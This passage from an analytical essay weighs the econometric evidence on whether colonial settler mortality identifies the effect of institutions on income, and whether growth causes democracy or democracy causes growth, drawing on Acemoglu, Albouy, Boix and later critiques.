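The cap doesn't correct errors below 250. Albouy objects that it removes much of the variation within Africa and so gives more weight to doubtful differences elsewhere, such as the one between Argentina and the United States. Hong Kong also remains a problem, because using the rate of 285 from soldiers stationed there would put it level with Mali under the cap. Johnson's newer mortality series is also capped at 250, so it depends on the same two assumptions.

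The next table shows how the cap changes the first stage and gives the confidence set for the effect of institutions with the cap.

| Countries and controls | Slope without cap | Slope with cap | Confidence set with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, no controls | −0.61 | −0.94 | 0.60 to 1.19 |
| 64, latitude and continent | −0.35 | −0.72 | 0.30 to 1.53 |
| 62, malaria and Albouy's campaign and labourer controls | −0.23 | −0.62 | −0.41 to 1.08 |
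| 28, no controls | −0.59 | −0.95 | 0.59 to 1.35 |
| 28, latitude and continent | −0.22 | −0.52 | −0.35 to 4.35 |
| 28, share of population of European descent | −0.29 | −0.49 | Below −5.04 or above −0.02 |

With the full sample, the cap resolves most of Albouy's criticisms. The exception is the regression that includes malaria, which Acemoglu and colleagues consider misleading because malaria today is partly a result of poverty. In the sample of 28, the result holds without controls but is fragile with some of them. Acemoglu and colleagues also concede that the cap is not enough when the small sample is combined with Albouy's classification of campaigns.

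Acemoglu and colleagues report one more version, in the small sample, that drops Gambia, corrects the classification and applies the cap. They describe the results as broadly similar to the original ones, which is true without controls. But with latitude and continent held constant, the confidence set runs from −0.10 to 1.28, which includes zero.

Leaving out Africa avoids the need for a cap and gives a first-stage slope of −1.21. But only 13 of the 37 remaining countries have their own death rates, and Albouy says the United States, Canada and New Zealand drive the result among those 13.

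### Predicting mortality from geography

Raphael Auer tried to get around the poor records in *A Solution to the Debate on Settler Mortality Rates* (2007) by replacing each country's recorded settler mortality with a rate predicted from a geographic model of disease. The prediction doesn't depend on whether a French column happened to meet an epidemic or drank dirty water. Auer found that predicted mortality was strongly related to institutions, both when he started from the original death rates and when he started from an earlier set of Albouy's revisions.

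He also checked countries that Europeans had never colonised. If an unhealthy climate damaged institutions in some general way, it should have done so there too. He found a strong effect on institutions in former colonies and none elsewhere, which fits the argument about settlers.

This is good evidence that the first stage is not just a product of bad data. But the instrument is now geography, and a climate that breeds disease might lower incomes directly. Auer's check concerns the effect of climate on institutions, so it does not rule this out.

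### What economists make of the dispute

In *Seeking Scientific Consensus*, Buchner, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 352 researchers which side they agreed with. Most of the people invited had cited one of the papers in the debate, and most of those who answered were economists. The survey ran from March to May 2024, before the Nobel prize. Respondents read a short, neutral summary of each paper and placed themselves on a scale from −10 (full agreement with the original authors) to 10 (full agreement with Albouy).

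About 38 percent of respondents leaned towards the original paper and 51 percent towards Albouy, while 11 percent were neutral. The average was 0.76, a small tilt towards Albouy, and the answers were spread across the whole scale. Respondents agreed strongly that institutions matter for development. They agreed much less with the argument that settler mortality shaped institutions, or with the paper's empirical results. Many of them evidently believe that institutions matter for reasons other than this paper, the most famous test of that claim.

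Only about 10 percent of the researchers whom Buchner and colleagues invited by name took part, and those with doubts about the original paper may have been more eager to respond. Many respondents also knew only one side well. In the survey's 2025 version, average familiarity was 74 for the original paper, 42 for Albouy's comment and 35 for the reply, on a scale from 0 to 100. Many therefore judged the reply, including its case for the cap, largely from a short summary.

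## What settler mortality can and cannot isolate

The 2001 results would be puzzling even if every death rate on the list were right. The ordinary least squares slope of log income on the expropriation risk score is 0.52, but the instrumented slope is 0.94. *Do Institutions Cause Prosperity?* (Mendez, 2026) replicates both estimates and reports that the second is 81 percent larger.

The instrumented slope is steeper than the ordinary regression slope. It should be shallower, because reverse causation and raters' tendency to score the institutions of thriving countries generously both make the ordinary slope too steep. Something else must be flattening the ordinary slope or exaggerating the instrumented one.

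### Three explanations for the gap

Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two estimates to noise in the institutional scores. Suppose two countries have equally safe property and equal incomes, but analysts mistakenly give one of them 8 and the other 6. Comparing the two suggests that a two-point difference in safety has no effect on income, and many such pairs would flatten the estimated slope. Settler deaths are unrelated to analysts' random mistakes, so the instrument avoids this problem. If noise explained the whole gap, about 55 percent of the variation in the scores would be genuine (0.52 ÷ 0.94) and the rest would be error.

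"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" checks for noise in the expropriation score by using a second measure of institutions, constraints on the executive, as an instrument for it. If the two measures have unrelated errors, this removes the noise but leaves in any reverse causation, as well as the influence of anything else that goes with both good scores and high incomes, such as schooling. The estimate is 0.87, so noise could be large enough to explain the gap. This is decent evidence that the scores are noisy, but it is not evidence that institutions cause higher incomes.

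In *Contemporary Governance & Contemporary Prosperity & Past Settler Colonialism & Its Ilk*, the economist Brad DeLong (2026) presents the gap as a dilemma. If the scores are accurate and the true effect is 0.94, prosperity must make governance much worse to bring the ordinary slope down to 0.52, which DeLong says contradicts what we know from political science and history. Otherwise, old death rates must measure what matters in modern institutions better than present-day experts do.

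A rough calculation supports the second half of the dilemma. Mortality accounts for 27 percent of the variation in the scores. If only 55 percent of the variation in the scores is genuine, mortality accounts for about 49 percent of the variation in the institutions that matter (0.27 ÷ 0.55), compared with 55 percent for the scores themselves. If wealth also improves institutions even slightly, the scores must be noisier still, and mortality predicts those institutions better than the scores do.

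This is less strange than it sounds, although DeLong finds it hard to accept. The scores mostly measure how governments have recently behaved, whereas income depends on how people expected to be treated over generations, and colonial death rates might be a good proxy for those expectations.

Both halves of the dilemma assume that the instrument is valid. If settler deaths also affected today's income by a direct route, for example by keeping out skills or trade, then

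instrumented estimate = true effect + (direct effect ÷ first-stage slope).

Suppose the true effect is only 0.52, and each unit of log mortality lowers log income by a further 0.256 through something other than institutions. The estimate would then be 0.52 + (0.256 ÷ 0.61), or 0.94. So the whole gap between 0.52 and 0.94 would appear if doubling the settler death rate directly cut today's income by about 16 percent.

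If noise in the scores is the explanation, the instrumented estimate should stay at about 0.94 whichever countries we include. If a direct route is the explanation, the estimate should be most exaggerated in samples where the first stage is weakest. The last column below shows the estimates that a direct route of constant strength would produce, again with a true effect of 0.52.

| Countries | First-stage slope | Ordinary slope | Instrumented slope | Predicted by a direct route |
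|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, without the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | −0.39 | 0.49 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| All 64 | −0.61 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 37, without Africa | −1.20 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The results look more like a direct effect of settler mortality on income than like noise alone, and Lal and colleagues found the same pattern in political science. But three overlapping samples are not enough to settle the question. The 1.28 estimate has a standard error of 0.36, so chance could explain its distance from 0.94. The 0.58 estimate is much more precise, but it may be lower because institutions matter less outside Africa.

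Acemoglu and colleagues defend against a direct route from settler mortality to present income mainly by showing that their estimate survives many controls. They add the identity of the colonial power, legal origin, religion, climate, soil, natural resources and ethnic divisions, and the slope for institutions stays between 0.71 and 1.30. This makes it unlikely that any one of those factors explains the result, but it is weaker evidence against other things that arrived with the settlers. When they control for the share of the population of European descent in 1975, that share has no significant effect, and the slope for institutions is 0.96. But within the margin of error, going from no European descent to complete European descent could multiply income by more than four or cut it by about 80 percent, so the test rules out very little.

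A third possibility is that both estimates are roughly right but describe different countries. An instrument reveals the effect of institutions only where it changed them. Suppose a point of safety raises log income by 0.94 in colonies where disease decided whether Europeans settled, and by 0.2 in colonies they would not have settled regardless of disease. The instrumented estimate would be 0.94, although the average effect would be much lower. *Late for History*, by Bisin and Moro, argues that such differences are likely in studies that trace present outcomes to historical events. If so, 0.94 is a poor guide to what a country would gain from better institutions acquired in some other way.

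### Four countries carry much of the result

The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had low settler mortality and are now rich, with very secure property. Acemoglu and colleagues say these four do not drive their results, because the estimated effect is larger without them. But dropping them also makes the first stage much weaker. Mortality then accounts for 13 percent of the variation in the scores instead of 27 percent, and the implied F-statistic is about 9, just under the usual threshold of 10.

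Fails and Krieckhaus (2010), in *Colonialism, Property Rights and the Modern World Income Distribution*, agree that British colonialism transformed the four countries, but they find no discernible effect of colonialism on property rights in most of the rest of the world. Part of the trouble is that the settlement data show little variation. Of the 40 African cases, 28 have no European settlers, and most of the others have very few.

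The claim of "no discernible effect" is stronger than the 2001 figures support, because the first-stage slope in those figures is three times its standard error without the four countries. Like Albouy, Fails and Krieckhaus adjust for many countries sharing a death rate. In one of their regressions, whether the instrument passes even a weak test of relevance depends on this adjustment.

The more worrying point is what remains once the four countries are gone. Multiplying the two slopes in the first row of the table (1.28 × 0.39) shows that log income still falls by about 0.50 for each unit of log mortality, compared with 0.57 in the full sample. So mortality predicts income almost as well as before, while its link with institutions shrinks by about a third. Fails and Krieckhaus report something similar for population density before colonisation, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the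 variation in modern incomes even without the four. If colonial conditions predict income better than they predict property rights, property rights may not be the main connection. (Noisy scores could hide part of the link, but random noise should hide it about equally in both samples.)

The clearest evidence for a theory about European settlement will naturally come from places where Europeans settled, so leaving out those places removes the cases in which the proposed cause was strongest. But four countries are a small basis for a general law, and these four also share a temperate climate and long-standing ties to Britain.

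### One instrument for several causes

Good instruments are rare, so economists reuse them. Researchers have used settler mortality to study schooling, malaria and limits on rulers, and to compare institutions with trade and financial development. Morck and Yeung (2011), in *Economics, History, and Causation*, call the result a tragedy of the commons. Each successful use of an instrument suggests another route by which it could affect the outcome, which casts doubt on all its other uses, including earlier ones.

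Some arithmetic shows why. Each unit of log mortality lowers log income by 0.57 and the expropriation score by 0.61. Suppose, to invent a figure, that it also lowers average schooling by one year. If β is the effect of a point of safety and γ the effect of a year of school, then

0.57 = 0.61 × β + 1 × γ.

This is one equation with two unknowns. A researcher who studies only institutions sets γ to zero and gets a β of 0.93, while one who studies only schooling sets β to zero and gets a γ of 0.57. Each attributes the entire difference in income to one cause, so they cannot both be right. A β of 0.5 and a γ of 0.265 would fit just as well. Marginal Revolution's *Are IVs Going the Way of the Atlantic Cod?* (2011) explains that a good instrument for one cause cannot also be a good instrument for another unless the researcher controls for the first.

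Using settler mortality as an instrument for both expropriation risk and constraints on the executive creates no conflict, because the two measure roughly the same thing. There is also no conflict if settler deaths affected schooling only through the institutions that later built the schools, since the gain from schooling would then be part of the effect of institutions. A conflict arises if settlers brought skills independently of the rules they set up, and we cannot determine from the instrument whether they did.

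The problem extends well beyond this one study. In *Blunt Instruments*, Bazzi and Clemens (2013) examine widely cited growth regressions and warn that many of the instruments may be invalid, weak or both. The working-paper version shows that top journals kept publishing such regressions.

### What a historical instrument measures

Even if settlers brought only institutions, timing poses another difficulty. Settler deaths shaped institutions around 1800, but the 2001 study measures them in 1985–95. Casey and Klemp (2021), in *Historical Instruments and Contemporary Endogenous Regressors*, work out what happens when institutions persist only in part.

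Suppose that low mortality gave one colony a score 4 points higher than another's in 1800, and that the gap has since narrowed to 2 points. Two centuries of safer property have left the first colony with more capital and better schools, and its log income is now higher by 1. The usual method divides 1 by today's gap of 2, which gives an effect of 0.5 per point. But it took a gap of 4 points in 1800 to produce that income difference, so the long-run effect is only 0.25 per point.

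In general, the instrumented estimate equals

η ÷ δ,

where η is the long-run effect of a one-point difference in the past and δ is the share of that difference that survives. The less institutions persist, the more the usual estimate overstates their long-run effect. It also overstates the effect of today's institutions on today's income, because it credits them with capital and schools that earlier institutions left behind. Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated part of this in a footnote to the 2001 paper. They wrote that institutions around 1900 should have some direct effect on present income through past investment.

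Casey and Klemp apply their correction to 56 former colonies, measuring institutions by constraints on the executive and using the capped death rates. With latitude and world region held constant, the usual method gives a slope of 0.43. They estimate that about 69 percent of a difference in constraints in 1900 survived to the 1960s. The period from 1800 to 1995 is three times as long, so they cube this figure and conclude that about a third survived. This gives a long-run effect of 0.14 per point. By this estimate, moving from the lowest score to the highest in 1800 would multiply income in the 1990s by about 2.4, while the usual method implies a factor of about 13.

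The logic is sound, but the estimate of 0.14 is very uncertain. Its standard error is 0.28, so the long-run effect could be zero or much larger than the usual estimate. The data are also consistent with full persistence, in which case no correction is needed.

Casey and Klemp support their correction with yearly data on constraints since 1800. Comparing each country with itself, they find that only about 60 percent of a change remains after a decade, and they suggest that the correction may therefore be too small. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because country fixed effects show only how fast a country returns to its own average, while link 4 of the vicious circle concerns lasting differences between countries. If those differences shrank at the same rate, even the largest possible gap in 1800 would have fallen to less than a thousandth of a point by 1995, and settler mortality could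 not predict modern constraints at all.

They also estimate a range for the effect of present-day institutions. If between 10 and 25 percent of the long-run effect came through channels other than today's institutions, each extra point of present-day constraints raises log income by 0.14 to 0.55. The whole range is positive, which supports link 1. But they chose the 10 to 25 percent to illustrate the method, and a larger share would lower the range.

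### When neighbours resemble each other

The tests so far treat countries, or groups of countries that share a death rate, as independent evidence. But neighbouring countries tend to be alike in climate, income, religion and much else, so a chance correlation can look like strong evidence.

In a hypothetical world of 64 countries, divided into eight regions of eight, one coin toss per region decides whether all its countries had high or low settler mortality, and a second, independent toss decides whether they are all rich or all poor today. There is still a 7 percent chance that mortality and income will line up in the same direction in at least seven of the eight regions. In that case, a researcher who treated each country as an independent observation would see at least 56 of 64 fitting the pattern, and would put the probability of such a coincidence at less than one in a billion.

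Conley and Kelly (2025), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how common this could be. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and gave each two unrelated characteristics, with nearby towns about as similar as in real data. A relationship counts as statistically significant when its t-statistic, the slope divided by its standard error, is above about 2. With unrelated data this should happen 5 percent of the time, but it happened in 38 percent of their simulations. The t-statistic was above 4 in 8 percent of them.

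They then re-examined one leading regression from each of 30 published studies that link modern outcomes to the distant past. They added controls for broad geographic patterns and calculated margins of error by grouping neighbouring places into a few large blocks. Most of the original studies had reported p-values of about 0.001 or less. After the changes, only two of the 30 results were significant at the usual 5 percent level.

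The 2001 settler-mortality study is among the 30, but Conley and Kelly tested only its first stage, the link between mortality and expropriation risk. With their geographic controls, the slope falls by more than half and its t-statistic drops from 4 to 1.5. The reversal of fortune is also among the 30, and its link between towns in 1500 and income today disappears when they add the controls and leave out Hong Kong.

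Two of their simulations help explain the settler mortality result. In one, they replaced the death rates with random numbers that clustered geographically but did not follow the broad differences between world regions. Only 0.3 percent of these random sets predicted institutions as strongly as the real death rates do. In the other, they replaced the institutional scores with invented ones that kept the broad regional differences but had no other connection with mortality. About 35 percent of these sets gave a relationship at least as strong as the real one. So the first stage depends heavily on contrasts between a handful of regions, such as sub-Saharan Africa and North America, though it is not a product of local coincidences.

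Conley and Kelly used the original death rates, without the later cap that strengthens the first stage. They do not claim to have disproved any study. They write that the effects of history may be large or trivial, and "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". Acemoglu and colleagues could also fairly reply that their theory is about contrasts between regions. Disease follows climate, which varies by region, so controlling for broad geography removes much of what they set out to explain. But regions differ in many ways besides settler deaths, and comparing a few regions cannot show which difference mattered.

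### How to separate the rules from the people

Bazzi and Clemens recommend reporting how badly the exclusion restriction must fail before a result disappears. For the 2001 estimate, the effect of institutions would fall to zero if doubling the settler death rate cut today's income by 33 percent through channels other than institutions. Readers can judge whether skills, trade and disease could plausibly account for a cut that large. Together they might, but institutions would then have no effect at all, which few economists believe.

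Researchers could also look for a second instrument that shifted institutions and skills in different proportions, which would let them separate the effects of the two. Acemoglu and Johnson did this for contract law, and Glaeser and his co-authors tried it for schooling but didn't get a clear answer. Better early records would help with partial persistence, because researchers could measure institutions as they were when settler deaths affected them.

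Cases in which the rules changed but the people stayed, such as the division of Korea, are more convincing than any of this. The French Revolution, which Cantoni and Yuchtman discuss as part of the laureates' work, provides others, because French armies imposed new laws on some German territories but not on their neighbours, without replacing the population. Morck and Yeung recommend that economists study such episodes as historians do, by weighing rival explanations against the details of each case. Such studies cannot produce a figure like 0.94 for the whole world, but they can show how one change of rules affected one population, with much less risk of attributing to institutions what the settlers themselves caused.

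## Does growth bring democracy, or democracy growth?

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) counts 122 changes from dictatorship to democracy between 1960 and 2010, and 71 in the other direction. In most of these cases the rules changed while the population stayed the same, which avoids the problem of separating the effects of institutions from those of settlers. But a country's income may influence when its political system changes. Economists who believe growth brings democracy think it does, and that this is why rich countries tend to be democracies.

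### Why growth might bring democracy

Lipset proposed the modernization hypothesis in 1959, treating industry, cities, wealth and education as parts of "one common factor" that brings democracy with it. Richer countries are still much more likely to be democracies. *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (Boix 2011) reports that in 1999, 94 percent of countries with incomes above $10,000 per person held free and competitive elections, compared with 18 percent of those below $2,000.

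Boix explains this as a choice by the rich, who can either accept elections or pay for repression. In a poor and unequal country where most wealth is land, elections are dangerous for them, because the majority may vote for heavy taxes and the rich can't move their land abroad to escape them. Growth makes elections less threatening. The rich feel the loss of a given sum less, and inequality tends to fall in the long run, so poorer voters demand less redistribution. More of the wealth is also capital that its owners can move abroad, which discourages high taxes. Once the expected taxes cost the rich less than repression would, they accept elections.

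The order of events is probably the best evidence for this view. Income accounted for only 1 percent of the variation in democracy between countries in 1850, but 47 percent by 1930. Some countries had therefore grown much richer than others before democracy spread, so mass elections cannot explain their head start. Limits on rulers could still explain it, and Boix thinks good legal and economic institutions started the growth that later led to democracy. More recently, South Korea grew fast before it became a democracy.

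Adam Przeworski and his co-authors studied the decades after 1950 and concluded that higher income helped democracies survive but did little to turn dictatorships into democracies. In a 1997 article, Przeworski and Fernando Limongi noted that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975.

Lipset's pattern, in which richer countries are more often democratic, could arise solely because democracies last longer in rich countries. Suppose that in every decade 20 percent of dictatorships become democracies, whatever their income, while 40 percent of poor democracies collapse but only 2 percent of rich ones do. In the long run, about 91 percent of rich countries would be democracies (20 ÷ 22), against 33 percent of poor ones (20 ÷ 60). Growth in this example makes democracies less likely to collapse but does not make dictatorships more likely to become democracies.

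Boix and Stokes (2003) reanalysed the same data and disagreed. They found that development made poor and middle-income countries more likely both to become democracies and to remain democracies.

### Comparing each country with itself

In their 2008 study, Acemoglu and colleagues tested the modernization hypothesis on 150 countries between 1960 and 2000. They measured democracy mainly with Freedom House's index of political rights, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and took a reading every five years. Their main regression is

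democracy now = α × democracy five years ago + γ × log income five years ago + country effect + year effect.

The country effect is the fixed effect described earlier, and the year effect accounts for worldwide trends. The coefficient γ is the effect of higher income on the score within five years. Part of each score carries over to the next period, so the eventual effect is larger, at γ ÷ (1 − α).

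Without country effects, γ is 0.072 and α is 0.706, which gives a long-run effect of about 0.245. Doubling a country's income would then eventually raise its democracy score by about 0.17, a third of the gap between Colombia and the United States. With country effects, γ falls to 0.010, and doubling income would raise the score by only about 0.01. Countries that grew faster between 1970 and 1995 did not democratize more than the rest.

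Acemoglu and colleagues also used two instruments for income. One is a country's past savings rate, which affects later income. The other is the income of its trading partners, since a boom in one country raises its partners' exports. Neither is perfect, because people may save less when they expect a change of regime, and a country may copy partners that become democratic, though controlling for the partners' democracy made little difference.

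The table shows the estimated effect of log income on the democracy score, with standard errors in brackets. The last column comes from regressions that leave out the earlier democracy score, so its figures are closer to the long-run effect.

| Method | With the earlier score held constant | Without the earlier score |
|---|---|---|
| No country effects | 0.072 (0.010) | 0.233 (0.013) |
| Country effects | 0.010 (0.035) | 0.054 (0.046) |
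| Country effects, savings as instrument | −0.020 (0.081) | −0.035 (0.094) |
| Country effects, partners' income as instrument | −0.120 (0.105) | −0.213 (0.150) |

The last column is strong evidence that the simple comparison exaggerates income's effect, because all three estimates with country effects are well below 0.233, even after allowing for chance. The middle column is less decisive, because 0.010 plus two standard errors is 0.080, slightly more than the original 0.072. A method that uses earlier values of democracy and income as instruments does exclude 0.072. So income probably matters much less than the simple comparison suggests, but these figures don't rule out a modest effect.

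A companion paper, *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2007), looked separately at the creation and survival of democracy and found no effect of income on either. The 2019 study again finds no effect of income level on transitions to democracy, but some effect on transitions away from democracy, which is close to what Przeworski and his co-authors had concluded.

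### Historical turning points

If income does not cause democracy, something else must explain why rich countries are democratic. Acemoglu and colleagues think that wealth and democracy have common historical causes, because countries set out on different political and economic paths at "critical junctures" such as colonisation, independence or the start of industrialisation. In Peru and Bolivia, large estates depended on repressed Indigenous labour, a system poorly suited to industry or elections. In the north-eastern United States, small farmers dominated and supported representative government, and established interests put up little resistance to new entrepreneurs.

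To test this, the 2008 study compares changes in income and democracy since 1500 across 135 countries. Countries whose incomes grew more also became more democratic, with a slope of 0.134. The slope falls to 0.047 after controls for religion, the date of independence and the limits on the executive just after independence. At that rate, income in a typical country of 1500 would have to rise from $566 to $984 billion a head to take it from full dictatorship to full democracy. Among former colonies, the link becomes statistically insignificant after controls for population density in 1500, early limits on the executive and the date of independence.

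This fits the theory of turning points but does little to confirm it. The study gives nearly every country the lowest possible democracy score for 1500, so the change in democracy since then is mostly the score in 2000. The control for early institutions, limits on the executive at independence, is also part of that score. Many African countries became independent only around 1960, so for them the control partly measures recent democracy, which could hide an effect of income. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that other explanations could fit the same pattern and that income might affect democracy over a century or more.

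### Longer records and a ceiling on the scores

The 2008 study also looked at 1875 to 2000 and found no effect, but it had only 25 countries with six observations each. The standard error is so large (0.093) that the result is compatible with a substantial effect. Boix instead used all sovereign countries for which he had data from 1820, when hardly any were democratic. With country and year effects included, he found that income did matter. In his ten-year data γ is 0.124 and the eventual effect is about 0.2. Doubling income would therefore raise the score by about 0.14 in the long run, and a tenfold rise, roughly what today's rich countries have experienced since the early nineteenth century, would raise it by about 0.46. (Boix gives 0.2 for a doubling, but that is the effect of multiplying income by about 2.7.)

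The effect of income on democracy weakens as countries grow rich. Boix calculated how countries that all start with a democracy score of 0.5 would change over ten years. A country with an income of $1,000 would end at 0.42, one with $4,000 at 0.60, one with $8,000 at 0.69 and one with $20,000 at 0.71. Above about $10,000, more income no longer makes a dictatorship more likely to democratise, though it still makes a democracy more likely to survive.

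Boix's instruments are less convincing than his longer data. One multiplies each country's relative income in 1850 by a time trend. Countries that were rich in 1850 differed from others in many ways, including their laws, and those differences could have promoted democracy later regardless of income. When he used trading partners' income and included year effects, as the 2008 study had, the instrument was weak and he found no clear positive effect.

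Benhabib, Corvalan and Spiegel (2011), in *Reestablishing the Income-Democracy Nexus*, note that almost a fifth of the Freedom House observations are at the maximum score, mostly from rich countries that stayed there throughout. Sweden could triple its income without its score rising, and an ordinary regression would count this as evidence that income has no effect. Benhabib and colleagues used methods designed for scores with a ceiling and a floor, and newer income data that covered more countries over longer periods.

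With both changes, the effect of income returned. For a country with the average score of 0.51, multiplying income by eight or nine would raise the predicted score to between 0.67 and 0.73. With the Freedom House index, neither change alone was enough. The working paper *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* goes further and argues that the 2008 method was bound to make income look insignificant.

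The point about the ceiling is right, but the new result is rather fragile. With the Freedom House and Polity scores, it loses statistical significance when Benhabib and colleagues control for the population's age structure. It is more robust with political scientist Tatu Vanhanen's index, which multiplies voter turnout by the vote share of parties other than the largest. That index has no effective ceiling, so it can keep rising in established democracies. But higher turnout in a country that already votes freely is different from a dictator losing power, which is the change that matters for the vicious circle.

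### Where and when growth loosens a ruler's hold

An average effect near zero could also result from large effects in opposite directions. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012) reran the 2008 regression in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, but allowed the effect of income to differ between groups of countries. Higher income was associated with more democracy in countries that had never been colonies and with less democracy in former colonies. Among former colonies, the effect also varied with colonial history and early institutions.

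This result is a reason to doubt that growth will undo extractive rule. If a narrow group already controls a country, it may spend extra income on more soldiers and patronage. However, colonies also differ from other countries in many other ways, including region, schooling and Cold War alliances, so colonial institutions may not explain the result.

Boix found that the effect of income on democracy also varied by period. There was no effect before 1849, a clear one from 1850 to 1920, none between the wars or at the height of the Cold War, and a large one from the late 1970s. He attributes these differences to the great powers. From 1815 the Holy Alliance of European monarchies crushed liberal revolts in Naples, Piedmont and Spain. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union blocked democracy among its satellites, and the United States often backed dictators in poor countries where it feared revolution.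 Fewer than half of countries with incomes above $3,000 were democracies during the Cold War, compared with about three-quarters between the wars. The share rose quickly to about 60 percent after the Soviet Union collapsed.

If Boix is right, the 2008 study mostly covers a period in which foreign powers kept growth from having its usual effect on democracy. The cases he describes are real, but the statistical support for his explanation is weaker than the number of countries suggests. He divides two centuries into only a few kinds of international order, and he drew the boundaries knowing when democracy had spread.

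In *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason*, Treisman finds that development goes with more democracy over 10 to 20 years, but that the change usually comes only after the leader in power has left. In the short run, faster growth helps a leader stay in power. Reformers who come to power in a dictatorship tend either to democratise or to lose office fairly soon, so the leaders who last are rarely reformers. A dictator who promotes growth to keep power may therefore be making democracy more likely after he leaves. In a later review, Treisman (2020) includes economic crises and military defeats among the events that can set off a move to democracy.

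South Korea shows why a leader's departure may not be enough to bring democracy. Park Chung-hee's assassination in 1979 did not lead to a transition, even after nearly two decades of fast growth. According to Boix, the United States preferred to keep the authoritarian system then because it feared another Iranian revolution. In 1987, when South Korea was richer, the United States strongly supported the transition.

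The delay also makes the modernization hypothesis harder to refute, since a supporter can always say that a rich dictatorship has not yet had its crisis. The 2008 study found no effect over ten or twenty years either, so Treisman's result depends on his fuller income data as well as the longer time span.

### The recession before the transition

Incomes usually fall before a dictatorship ends, and any estimate of democracy's effect on growth has to account for this. "Dictatorships collapse when they're having economic problems," Acemoglu told MIT News.

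In a hypothetical country, income is normally 100. A recession cuts it to 90, the dictator falls, and income returns to 100 over five years, as it would have done anyway. A researcher who measures growth from the year of the transition will credit democracy with an 11 percent gain. One who compares average income before and after the transition may conclude that democracy did harm, because income was still below 100 during the recovery. Acemoglu and colleagues (2019) suggest that this explains much of the disagreement in earlier research, where studies of growth rates tended to find a benefit and studies of income levels usually found none.

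The 2019 study covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. It counts a country as democratic only if several sources agree, which removes many spurious changes. To deal with the recession, it compares countries whose incomes had followed similar paths in recent years. The preferred regression is

log income now = β × democracy + γ₁ × log income last year + … + γ₄ × log income four years ago + country effect + year effect.

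The estimate of β is 0.787, meaning that democracy raises income by about 0.8 percent in the first year. The four γs add up to 0.963, so most of each year's gain carries over to the next, and the gains accumulate. In the long run they reach

0.787 ÷ (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21 percent.

After 25 years the estimated gain is 16.9 percent, which the study rounds to "about 20". Allowing for chance, the gain could be between about 6 and 27 percent.

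The regression assumes that a country that became democratic would otherwise have grown like countries with a similar recent economic record that stayed undemocratic. That is plausible in many cases where a recession brought down the dictator. It fails if whatever removed the dictator, such as the end of a civil war, would have improved the economy anyway. The study's second method estimates how likely each dictatorship was to democratise, given its recent income, and gives more weight to the most comparable countries. It finds gains of 20 to 25 percent but depends on much the same assumption.

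### Regional waves as an instrument

Democracy tends to spread in regional waves, as in Latin America in the 1980s and eastern Europe after 1989. Acemoglu and colleagues use these waves as an instrument. If many dictatorships in a region have recently become democracies, another dictatorship there is more likely to follow, even if its own economy hasn't changed. The instrumented estimate is a gain of about 25 percent after 25 years, and some versions give more.

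For the instrument to be valid, a regional wave must affect a country's growth only by making that country more democratic. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2014), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, an earlier version of the study, say this condition must hold once they control for past income in the country and the region. Those controls account for a shared recession, but they do less to account for changes that arrive with a wave and raise income later. In eastern Europe, for example, democracy came together with the end of central planning and new access to western markets. A neighbour's democratisation can also raise a country's income without changing how that country is governed, if it brings peace or opens a border.

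The instrument removes one important bias, since a country's own economic troubles can no longer determine when it democratizes. I treat the similar result as only moderate support for the main estimate, because regional changes could affect both democracy and growth.

### How well the 20 percent figure holds up

The long-run estimate is sensitive to small changes in the γs because calculating it involves dividing by a small number. If the γs added up to 0.973 instead of 0.963, the same first-year effect would imply a long-run gain of 29 percent, and if they added up to 0.953, the gain would be 17 percent. The study's own estimates of the long-run gain range from 12 to 35 percent among those that include at least four years of past income.

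Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2019), in *Mastering Panel 'Metrics*, examined biases that arise when researchers estimate many country effects from only a few years of data. Their estimates of the long-run gain range from 16 to 26 percent. The effect remains after these biases are corrected, but the correction cannot account for causes that the regression omits. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) reanalysed the 148 countries with at least 24 years of data, and its estimates of the immediate effect are very similar to those of the 2019 study.

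World events can also affect countries unequally, and a year effect removes only what is common to all countries. High interest rates in the early 1980s, for example, hurt indebted Latin American countries more than most others, and several of those countries became democracies soon afterwards. *Inference in Unbalanced Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2020) develops a method for such shocks and applies it to the 2019 data. It also notes that only 88 of the 175 countries changed regime, so all the evidence on what happens after a transition comes from about half the sample.

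Markus Eberhardt's *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness* (2022) allows the effects of democracy and of common shocks to differ between countries. The estimated average long-run gain from democracy is then around 10 percent, about half the usual figure.

The most direct challenge is *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth* (2016), by Jessica Ruiz Pozuelo, Amy Slipowitz and Guillermo Vuletin. They asked 165 country experts why each country had become democratic, and excluded the transitions that economic turmoil had caused. They found no sign that democracy raised growth after the remaining transitions. This is a sensible way to address the problem of timing, and it uses information that income figures lack. But it leaves fewer cases, which makes a gain of less than 1 percent a year hard to detect, and the experts already knew how each country had fared, which may have influenced their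 answers.

Reusing old instruments is unlikely to settle the question. *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2021) uses settler mortality, population density in 1500 and British legal origin as instruments for democracy, but other researchers have already used them as instruments for other causes.

Overall, democracy more likely than not makes countries modestly richer, and the gain is probably closer to 10 to 20 percent than to the largest estimates. There is quite strong evidence against the claim that democracy usually makes countries poorer.

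### Can both be true?

Growth and democracy can each encourage the other, but the effects are too weak to set off a runaway process. If democracy raised income by 20 percent, Boix's estimate implies that the extra income would raise the democracy score by only about 0.04.

The modernization hypothesis is compatible with the recession that typically precedes a transition to democracy. A sudden fall in income can bring down a ruler, while a high level of income makes a democracy more likely to replace him and survive. These effects work in opposite directions in the data, so the recessions may have obscured the long-run effect of income in the 2008 study. Acemoglu and colleagues had argued that any remaining bias would probably exaggerate the effect of income, but they also noticed that economic crises tended to come before democracy.

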